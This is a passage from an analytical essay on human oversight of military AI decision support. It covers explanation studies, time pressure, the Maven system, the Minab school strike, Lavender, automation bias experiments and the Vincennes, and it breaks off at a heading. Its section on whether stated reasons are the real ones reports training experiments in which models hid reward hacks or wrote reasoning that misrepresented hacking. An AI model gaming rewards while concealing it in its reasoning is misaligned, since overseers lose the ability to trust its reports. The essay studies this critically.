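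The experiment is also relevant to systems that merge several sensors, as the officer's does. Some participants saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical data alone. When the two conclusions agreed, seeing them reduced the rate at which people overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing the conflict made no difference. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate in both cases. An officer who sees video, heat readings and phone signals all pointing to an empty building would probably feel reassured too. In a real system, agreement may be some evidence that the advice is right, but it is weaker evidence than it appears if one cause could explain all three readings, such as a family lying still in the cellar with their phones off.

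*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to military work. In it, 57 participants with AI experience checked 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones, six of which the AI had judged wrongly. One group saw only the AI's verdicts, another had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a chatbot that gave the same explanations in plain language.

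| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

The last row is worrying because people who had worked out the right answer usually gave it up once they had explanations for the wrong one. The chatbot was the most persuasive, even though it did not make people more accurate than the dashboard did. The groups were small. The study also deliberately included alerts where the AI was confident and wrong, so it cannot show how people would use a confidence figure that matched how often the AI was right.

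Whether such a trade is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do. For used cars, three more correct answers in a hundred is a gain. But the officer at the apartment building may have been right to hold fire. If a fluent explanation persuades the officer to fire, the people inside don't benefit from the recommendations that other officers rightly accepted.

Some evidence is more favourable. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which causal explanations helped people to recognise when the AI was wrong. People also became more suspicious when a visual and a written explanation conflicted, whereas the car buyers ignored conflict. The results may be mixed because only some explanations lead people to something they can check. Mishra and colleagues note that their explanations described how the AI had reached its advice and added no evidence about the car. In *Enhancing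 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, and people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. These correlations are weak, and perhaps people who trust the AI just don't bother with the evidence. But they fit the submarine sketch, where the heatmap was useful because it led the officer to look at the harpoon.

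Hardly any of this evidence comes from soldiers. Kahn and colleagues write that little is known about how militaries interact with AI. Research on explanations rarely involves users of any kind, judging by the title of a Pentagon-supported study, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025). Operators may also not look at explanations at all. In a simulated triage by van der Waa and colleagues, health workers did not look at most of the explanations they were offered.

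### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation can also mislead because it does not match what produced the output. For feature attributions there is a fairly direct check, which Nguyen and colleagues included in their design. They take the features that the explanation ranks highest, replace them with values drawn from other cases, run the system again and measure the fall in its estimate:

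fall = original estimate − average estimate with the top features replaced

If the officer's bar chart ranks the missing phone signals as the most important factor, replacing them with ordinary phone traffic should sharply lower the estimated chance that the building is empty. If the estimate barely changes, the chart is probably wrong about what mattered.

The problem is harder with language models because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and an operator could easily take that text for the explanation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the written reasoning as well as on the answers. The concern was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. During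 training, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the pressure on the written reasoning was probably the cause.

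*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an even plainer mismatch in experiments with open models. When training included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the model learned to hack its reward while its written reasoning described actually solving the problem. An operator who read that reasoning would have found nothing wrong with it.

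These were training experiments, and nobody has shown that a military system behaves this way. Even at the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks. Written reasoning is therefore useful to investigators, who can look for patterns across thousands of cases, but an operator relying on it in a single case can't tell whether the model has left something out. Future models may also write out less of their reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text.

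A safer design would have the language model put into words an attribution that engineers can test, as the drone chatbot did. This makes the explanation's content easier to verify, but people can evidently still be talked out of a correct judgement.

### Explaining a choice and justifying it

Even an accurate explanation that the officer has read and understood shows only why the system ranked artillery first. Brand and Nannini distinguish the motivating reasons behind an output from good reasons for acting on it, and leave the operator to judge whether the system's reasons are good. Wood fears that soldiers will skip this judgment, because a person who has often seen a system perform well may come to treat its explanations as something like justifications.

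In the apartment building case, the system recommends artillery because it weights a civilian death at less than 1.25 times a soldier's death. This fully and correctly explains why artillery ranks above approaching, but it doesn't show that the weighting is right. Margalit and Walzer, who want soldiers to take more risk to spare the people inside, could accept the explanation and reject the weighting. Someone who puts the soldiers' lives first might think that even equal weights favour the civilians too much. Others would deny that any fixed number could settle such a case. They disagree without misunderstanding the system, so a better explanation would not bring them closer to agreement. An officer who has seen the number at least knows what weighting the recommendation relies on, but still has to decide whether a civilian's life should count for that much.

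## Timely information: knowing enough while there is still time to decide

Deciding how much a civilian's life should count takes time, and an officer whose soldiers are under fire has little of it. Timely information requires both enough knowledge and enough time to use it. Operators need to know about the situation (who is in the building, what the fighters are doing) and about the system (which sensors are working, how old its readings are). They can meet one requirement without the other. A planner may have weeks to examine a target but never see the photograph that would have ruled it out, and the crew of an air-defence gun may have a perfect radar picture but only two seconds to decide.

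### The decision window

The decision window opens when the relevant information reaches the operator's screen. It closes at the last moment when an order can still change the outcome. Four steps have to fit into it:

noticing + understanding + deliberating + acting ≤ decision window

Reading the report of children at a window and getting the order to the guns took 17 of the officer's 20 seconds, assuming the officer was already looking at the screen. If the officer takes four seconds to notice the message, the total is 21 seconds, and the order comes too late even if the officer knows at once what to do.

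When there is little time to decide, people usually cut deliberation. They can't speed up the radio link or read much faster, but they can think less and still send the order in time. A designer who tests only whether operators respond before the deadline could therefore miss that they have stopped deliberating.

Air defence is the extreme case of having little time to decide. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, describes how automation turned operators into supervisors who had nothing useful to do for long periods and then had a couple of seconds to authorise or stop an attack. Someone who has been idle for hours probably needs longer to notice and understand what is happening. Bode counts such problems among the factors behind two cases of friendly fire and the shooting down of three airliners.

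More time to decide isn't always better, because the information ages while the officer deliberates. If a heat reading is three minutes old when it appears, the officer takes two minutes to decide and the shells take one minute to arrive, the strike relies on information that is six minutes old, and a family can enter a building in that time. The problem is worse for loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle until they find something to hit. The anti-personnel models that Bode examined can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours, so the scene may have changed completely since the launch.

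### Thirty plans an hour

An operator may have a comfortable window for one decision and still run out of time because other decisions are waiting. Suppose that a system produces 30 plans an hour and that a careful review takes four minutes. (These figures are invented.) The work that arrives each hour is

30 plans × 4 minutes = 120 minutes.

If 30 plans arrive every hour and each needs four minutes of review, one operator can give each plan at most two minutes. An operator who takes the full four minutes falls behind by 15 plans an hour and has 120 waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift.

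Two operators have exactly the 120 minutes an hour that the reviews require, so they can keep up only if plans arrive at regular intervals, no review runs over, and neither operator is interrupted. Real work comes in bursts, and idle time in a quiet spell can't be saved for the next rush, so the queue keeps growing. With three operators, each is busy two thirds of the time. In the textbook queueing model, where plans arrive at random and review times vary widely around the average, a plan then waits just under two minutes on average for review. That may be fine for a target that will still be there tomorrow, but it is too long for guns that fire in 20 seconds.

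The average also hides how much time the most important plans need. Perhaps 25 of the 30 are easy and need two minutes each, while the other five, likely the ones involving families, need 14 minutes each. The total is again 120 minutes, but a lone operator who gives every plan two minutes reviews the easy ones properly and gives the hard ones a seventh of the time they need.

### Maven and the war against Iran

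The American military's Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is the software company Palantir, can bring targets to a decision maker at a much higher rate than before. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Image-recognition models put yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite and drone pictures. The user picks one, compares the time, distance and fuel for each weapon that could reach it, and orders the strike from the same screen. Staff previously had to move each detection by hand through eight or nine separate systems.

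The best-known claim about Maven is that it let about 20 people do work that once took over 2,000. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). Probasco interviewed soldiers and contractors and watched one of the exercises where the army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. The corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in American history. But the 20 people were in exercises, where units fired at practice targets and no civilians could die, and Probasco does not report how often either group chose a wrong target. CSET, Probasco's own institute, later left out the fact that these were exercises when it wrote that a 20-person team had accomplished what required 2,000 in 2003.

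Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. If a cell of 20 people had to do this alone, with one person per decision, each decision could take at most 72 seconds.

The war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was the first large test. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

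These numbers don't prove that people reviewed the targets carelessly. A thousand targets a day is about 42 an hour, and three reviewers working round the clock could in principle just about keep up if they spent four minutes on each. If a proper check means comparing old and new imagery for four hours, the same thousand targets need 4,000 hours, or 500 people on eight-hour shifts. It also matters when people did the checking. Defense One (2026) describes how American intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools, before planners turn the database into orders. Staff had presumably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war, when no enemy was forcing them to hurry.

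Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decisions and that AI could turn hours or days of work into seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He did not say how long humans took to make those decisions. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed.

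### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. The Intercept (2026) had earlier reported a preliminary American finding that the military mistook the school for part of the naval base next door and relied on long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency.

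*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays more detailed American reporting on the later Pentagon inquiry. The school site had once been military, but commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst spotted the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it.

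The crucial fact had been on file for about six years, and a few more minutes on the day would have helped only someone who thought to look for it. The staff who relied on Maven seem to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the target was sound, although nobody had set up the software to check this. They lacked information about the system as much as about the target, because an operator needs to know what the software does *not* check.

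It is less clear what else AI contributed. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, thought it increasingly certain that Claude, the language model built into Maven, had identified the school as a target. Accounts of the inquiry don't support that, and instead describe old data, staff cuts and too much reliance on Maven. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software could well be good at spotting that a picture is eight years old. But the new check will help only if staff know what it covers. Otherwise, they may make the same assumption again.

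### Twenty seconds for each target

The reports about Lavender, the Israeli system that marked suspected militants in Gaza, are the most widely cited evidence that AI leaves people no time to decide. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham (2024, *‘Lavender’*) that the army relied almost completely on the system in the first weeks, when it marked as many as 37,000 people. They said the army did not require officers to check why the system had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. This was despite an error rate of about 10%, which would mean thousands of people were wrongly marked.

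The figure of 20 seconds per target came from one of the six officers. Common Dreams quotes the officer as saying that they handled "dozens" of targets every day and added nothing except a stamp of approval. A strike still required a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians. The 20 seconds were therefore spent deciding whether a man was a militant, and other people may have spent longer deciding whether to bomb his house.

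In a statement published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the army denied the main claims. It said that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that it used no AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders had to assess military advantage and civilian harm for every strike. The statement mostly describes what army directives require, while the officers described what people did. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, points out that both accounts could therefore be true, and that the army did not explicitly deny the 20 seconds.

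The Israeli air force said that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty to check them, and finds it implausible that so few could have done so diligently. But if they divided the targets among themselves, they would have had nearly 17 minutes for each, which is short for a strike on a family home and perhaps ample for a rocket launcher that analysts had already confirmed. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a comment on the article that a lawyer need not review every target, and that Elliott trusted anonymous sources too readily.

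Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong to suggest that operators had only seconds to decide. In their view, officers' use of Lavender reflected how much certainty their commanders demanded before a strike. They cite a 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, which found that vetting a target from Lavender or the Gospel, a related system, took from three minutes to five hours.

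That range is evidence against 20 seconds as a general rule, but the same investigation also contains evidence of minimal checks. The army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. Another person said that at certain times the only check was whether the target was male, which is what Abraham's source had said. Practice most likely varied a lot between units and weeks, and some officers probably did approve targets in seconds. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody can fully verify such claims without access to the army's systems.

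Kahn and colleagues are more convincing about the cause. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, so an officer who did "dozens" a day should have had hours to spare, unless other duties filled them or each target needed an answer at once. The officer seems to have stopped at 20 seconds because superiors accepted that as enough. If so, more time to decide would have changed little, because the officer was not using the time already available.

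### When more information makes the decision worse

More information helps only if the operator can find what matters in it. Israeli analysts learned that Hamas members used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, but their software could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit. "Do I really want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza?" one person told the Washington Post. Skimming a thousand intercepted conversations at ten seconds each takes almost three hours, and an analyst who has heard 900 harmless ones will find it hard to stay alert.

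A warning can also arrive too late to use. If the message about the children reaches the officer four seconds before the guns fire, the officer has no time to stop the firing. But the message may still break the officer's concentration on another decision, and an investigator who reads the log will see that the officer had the information. Delays between people matter too. According to the Washington Post's sources, an Israeli analyst obtained Hamas's plans for breaking through the border before October 2023 but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. Two former military leaders blamed a growing emphasis on technology, which they said had weakened a culture where junior analysts could brief commanders directly.

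Fast systems also make operators depend on the data the system selects. One Israeli unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a campaign against about 50 buildings. Its software estimated how many people were in the district by counting the phones connected to a nearby cell tower, then divided this by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, a green light appeared and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

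Suppose 2,000 people normally live in a district and phone data indicate that 400 remain. That is 20%, so the light is green. But the 400 may have gathered in a few buildings, and a district average can't show which. The soldier who described the method also objected that it missed people whose phones were off or out of battery, and children who had no phone. More phone data would not have fixed these problems. The soldier thought calling the residents would have been more accurate but much slower.

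The commander who saw the green light could decide in seconds and may have felt well informed. Other commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. Automation bias makes this worse, but even a careful person would struggle to doubt evidence without knowing where it came from or what it leaves out. A system with many sources can still leave out important information. Central Command's Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS, but the note about the school was stored elsewhere.

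### When AI frees time to think

People who favour such systems reply that software can give operators back some of their time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. This is an estimate, and Cukor has a stake in the project, but the problem is real. CSIS cites a satellite company's claim that one person would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Manual tasks such as copying coordinates from one screen to another take up operators' time without helping them deliberate.

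Whether the operator gets the saved time depends on what commanders do with it. Suppose that an analyst needs 100 minutes per target and, as in Cukor's estimate, spends 97 gathering data and three thinking. New software cuts the gathering to seven minutes. The thinking time left for each target is

100 ÷ number of targets − 7 minutes.

| Targets per 100 minutes | Thinking time per target |
|---|---|
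| 1 | 93 minutes |
| 5 | 13 minutes |
| 10 | 3 minutes |
| 12 | 1 minute 20 seconds |

At five targets, the analyst produces more than before and also thinks about each one for longer. At ten, all the saved time goes into output, and above ten the analyst spends less time thinking about each target than when copying was done by hand. CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement. That is possible in the upper rows of the table, but CSIS gives no measurements showing which row applies to the analysts in the Iran war.

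Militaries have strong reasons to use the time AI saves to act faster. An enemy may move, and commanders and companies can count strikes much more easily than good decisions. CSET argues that AI could speed up the planning of daily air missions while preserving human judgement, and sees a chance to revisit the traditional 72-hour timetable. Planners could also keep the 72 hours and use the time saved to examine difficult targets. In Gaza, software that searched satellite pictures cut a week of work to 30 minutes, but the Israeli army still loosened its checks at the start of the war. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army who wants Western militaries to adopt AI, told the Washington Post that AI had transformed the pace of the work but not its quality.

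AI frees time for deliberation when commanders limit the number of plans per operator, or add staff as the number grows, and when operators can take longer over a hard case without a superior counting it against them. The software also has to do its work before the time to decide begins. If a tool spends the night finding out who lives in an apartment building, an officer has more time to think during the fight than if the same facts arrive as the shooting starts and still have to be read. Against an incoming missile, even the best preparation may leave only seconds, so people can deliberate only if they make the decision in advance. The officer at the apartment building may have several minutes, provided the soldiers can stay behind cover and nobody is waiting for an answer on 29 other plans.

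## Inspecting and overriding the machine's plan

Suppose the officer at the apartment building does have several minutes, and the system has explained why it ranks artillery first. The officer still hasn't read the plan, which sets the gun position, type of shell, number of rounds and time to fire. Any of these could be wrong even if the ranking is right.

### What the operator has to see

To check a plan, the officer needs to know its purpose, its assumptions, which options the system rejected and how much harm the system predicts. A screen can show all of this in a form that nobody could check. The entries below are invented.

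| | Hard to check | Possible to check |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Neutralise threat" | Stop the fire from the roof within ten minutes |
| Assumptions | "Civilian presence unlikely" | Nobody is inside, because the sensors picked up no phones; they cannot reach the cellar |
| Rejected options | "Alternatives scored lower" | Approaching, because it would cost one soldier's life on average; withdrawing, because the enemy would keep the street |
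| Expected harm | "Low risk to civilians" | 15% chance that civilians are inside; if so, six would die on average |

The officer can compare the right-hand column with what they know. If an armoured vehicle will arrive in 20 minutes and the soldiers can hold out until then, the ten-minute goal is wrong. The list of rejected options also shows that the system never evaluated looking for a neighbour who knows the residents.

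The officer needs what engineers call situation awareness. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes its three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. At the apartment building, the officer might perceive that the guns will fire at 14:10, understand that the shells will hit the roof, and foresee that the wall may fall on the house next door. Simplifying the display doesn't necessarily help, because Puscas reports that many specialists in the field think a simple screen only hides a system's complexity from its users.

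Inspection also takes time. Amoroso and colleagues make this point about nuclear early warning, where a missile typically hits less than half an hour after launch. AI might detect a launch sooner, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so people would have to verify the warning, and that could use up all the time the AI had saved. The same is true whenever a rare error would be catastrophic, although software may speed up some of the checking.

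People who try to check everything an AI does may do it badly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI had marked 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about learning where the AI tended to go wrong, or concentrating on borderline cases. The study involved a few small groups checking test marks, so the result is only suggestive. Selective checking also misses errors that reviewers don't expect. A reviewer looking for borderline cases would not have stopped at the school in Minab, because it was listed in the targeting data as part of a naval base, with no sign of doubt.

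### What an override needs

Faas and colleagues take four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work. The person must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, be in control of themselves (a very tired person may not be), and want to do the job properly. An abort button can meet only the first condition, and it often fails to do so.

An officer in the field who wants to stop the guns needs the authority to cancel the fire mission. If only headquarters has that authority, the officer can object but can't override the plan. The officer also needs a working link to the guns, and the order must arrive before they fire. If the enemy jams the radio, the guns may fire on schedule unless the designers made them wait for a final confirmation.

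The officer also needs a feasible alternative, which designers can easily forget. If the soldiers have no smoke, no vehicle and no second plan, the officer is formally free to reject artillery, but doing so means leaving them under fire.

### A veto is less than a choice

Someone with a veto can stop the plan in front of them. Someone with a choice can pick any feasible option, including ones the system didn't propose. Suppose that the officer, given a free hand, would rank the options like this:

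1. Pin the fighters down and find a neighbour.
2. Approach the building.
3. Use artillery.
4. Do nothing for now.

The system proposes artillery, and the officer can only approve or reject it. Rejecting it would mean doing nothing while the soldiers are under fire, so the officer approves. The log will show that a human agreed to the strike, although it was the officer's third preference out of four. A veto prevents only plans that the operator thinks are worse than the result of refusing. Whoever decides what the system proposes, and what happens after a refusal, controls most of the outcome.

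The veto is weaker still if the plan goes ahead unless somebody objects, because an operator busy with something else then approves it without looking at it.

In principle, decision-support systems usually also let operators revise the advice, and a broad power to revise gives them a real choice. But operators may seldom use it. As Amoroso and colleagues point out, the proposed targets are in plain view, while thinking of alternatives takes effort, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman found that people tend to treat what they can see as all there is. People also stay close to the first suggestion they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. An officer who starts from a plan for 12 shells may cut it to eight without asking whether to fire at all. Operators may also expect to be blamed if an override goes wrong.

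### What an imperfect reviewer achieves

Even a willing operator with every means to intervene will make mistakes. Suppose that a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The operator catches 40% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 2% of the 950 sound ones. That stops 20 errors, lets 30 through and blocks 19 sound plans. Of the 961 plans that the operator approves, 30 are wrong:

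30 ÷ 961 = 3.1%.

Without review, 5% of the plans would have been wrong. An operator who catches only 10% of the errors reduces that to 4.6%, which is very little improvement, and still blocks 19 sound plans. The last two columns of the table show the same two operators with a better system that makes only ten errors.

| | 50 wrong, catches 40% | 50 wrong, catches 10% | 10 wrong, catches 40% | 10 wrong, catches 10% |
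|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors stopped | 20 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Errors approved | 30 | 45 | 6 | 9 |
| Sound plans blocked | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of approved plans that are wrong | 3.1% | 4.6% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

In this example, improving the system does more good than improving the operator, but it also makes the operator's job harder. When the system makes 50 errors, the more careful operator is right in 20 of 39 rejections, but when it makes ten, the operator is right in only four of 24. An operator who keeps hearing that their rejections were mistaken will probably stop making them.

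Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If an approved error kills a family and a blocked plan only causes a short delay, stopping 20 errors easily justifies 19 delays. That may no longer be true if the blocked plans would have saved soldiers under fire.

Commanders can't judge a reviewer by counting overrides. The operator who catches 40% of 50 errors rejects 39 plans in total, but someone who rejected 39 plans at random would catch only about two. The calculation also depends on someone eventually learning which 50 recommendations were wrong. With strikes, people may never find out which ones were wrong, or may disagree about it.

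### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

In the example, automation bias, or relying too much on the machine, lowers the share of errors the operator catches. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The staff who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence about Minab seem to have made an error of omission.

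The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. It leads operators to block more sound plans. The same person can show both tendencies. Amoroso and colleagues cite evidence of "selective adherence", in which people follow advice when it fits what they already believe, including their stereotypes. An officer who does this would approve wrong targets in a district they distrust and reject sound ones elsewhere.

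Reliable systems encourage automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Puscas likewise writes that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to notice a failure and take over in time. Reliable systems can still be worth using. In the last column of the table, the reviewer catches only one error in ten, yet the approved plans contain far fewer errors than in the first column, though the errors that remain are the ones people are least prepared to catch.

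### Nine thousand people and some aeroplanes

How much people know about AI may affect whether they trust it too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly.

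In most of these rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that novices are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot judge it better. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence.

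The results fit that interpretation but don't establish it, because switching is not the same as automation bias. The switching rate includes both people who corrected a mistake and people who gave up a right answer. The low rate among the best informed could mean that they resisted bad advice, or that they ignored good advice too. An appendix offers some support for the first explanation. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

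There are two other reasons for caution. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice, so some of the switching was probably sensible. Also, only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so very few were at the top of the knowledge scale.

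### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They also separated good switches from bad ones, using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could work out the right answer from a guide.

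In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include rounds where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

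The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in training. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them. The comparison group hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The description did not predict whether the advice was right in this experiment, but it usually would in real life, so the cadets were better calibrated in a useful sense. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. That evidence counts against the assumption that soldiers will simply approve whatever a machine suggests.

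It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training helped, but say they can't prove it. AI background did not predict mistakes in their statistical model, which counts against the idea that knowing about AI protects people. Perhaps the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. The model controls for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. If skill is the reason, people are hard to mislead when they can do the task without the machine. That would be encouraging for aircraft recognition but less so for the officer's decision, because the officer can't see into the apartment building.

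The study reports algorithm aversion, or the rejection of good advice, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. The cadet figure is a poor measure of aversion because it apparently includes cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about four out of nine, which gives roughly 520 rounds with advice, close to the 516 the study counts.

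The setting was also far from combat. The cadets earned a small course bonus for taking part, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The experiment could not test errors of omission. The cadets gave their own answers before they saw the advice, which probably protected them from anchoring, whereas an officer with a decision-support system will often see the recommendation first.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

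Outside the laboratory, the American Patriot air-defence system was involved in two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, according to Horowitz and Kahn. One of the aircraft was a British Tornado. Failures in the system's automated tracking and its identification of friend and foe contributed to the accidents. So did the organisation's established practice of relying on the automated settings, even though people could have overridden the machine.

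Experts disagree about whether the USS Vincennes's attack on an Iranian airliner in 1988 was a similar case. Puscas and Wood blame excessive trust in the ship's Aegis system, whereas Kahn and colleagues count the case as algorithm aversion. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) doesn't fully support either account.

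The investigators had the ship's data tapes, which recorded what Aegis detected and which buttons the crew pressed. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed their report, wrote that the sensor data were accurate but that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People had to do that, so the crew had no correct identification from Aegis to reject.

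The crew made the wrong identification themselves. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. An operator picked up a military identification signal, probably from another aircraft on the ground, and linked it to the airliner. The equipment did not follow a moving target automatically, so the operator had to adjust its range by hand. Someone then entered the airliner into the system as an F-14 fighter.

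Aegis also picked up the airliner's civilian signal, but the crew knew that Iranian military aircraft could send both civilian and military signals. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an officer had a sailor check the flight schedule. The sailor did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones and the airliner was late.

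The altitude reports are harder to understand. One crew member repeatedly announced, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have seen that it was climbing on the console in front of him, but he passed the report on without looking. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told investigators. The large screens that the captain and his main advisers used could not show altitude.

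The captain, Will Rogers, practised "command by negation", under which subordinates act unless the commander objects. He was fighting small boats at the time and relied on his advisers to tell him what was in the air. He used his veto once. His adviser wanted to fire on the aircraft at 20 miles, but Rogers waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. When it came within about ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide, and he fired.

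Aegis therefore had evidence of an airliner, as Kahn and colleagues say, but they are wrong that it had identified one. Puscas is right to criticise the displays, but too much trust in the machine doesn't explain why people ignored a correct altitude reading. They trusted each other and a label that one of them had typed in.

The reviewers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. The chairman thought the ship would have treated the aircraft as a possible threat even without the F-14 label. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. The American military was investigating itself and had no access to evidence such as the airliner's flight recorder. But the altitude data came from the ship's own tapes and reflected badly on the crew, which makes them more credible.

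A general instruction to trust the machine less would have helped the Patriot operators, who trusted it too much. It would not have helped the crew of the Vincennes, and might have done harm, because they needed to look at the machine more often. They could have settled the disputed fact by glancing at a console, if anyone had been responsible for checking.

### What a language model might propose

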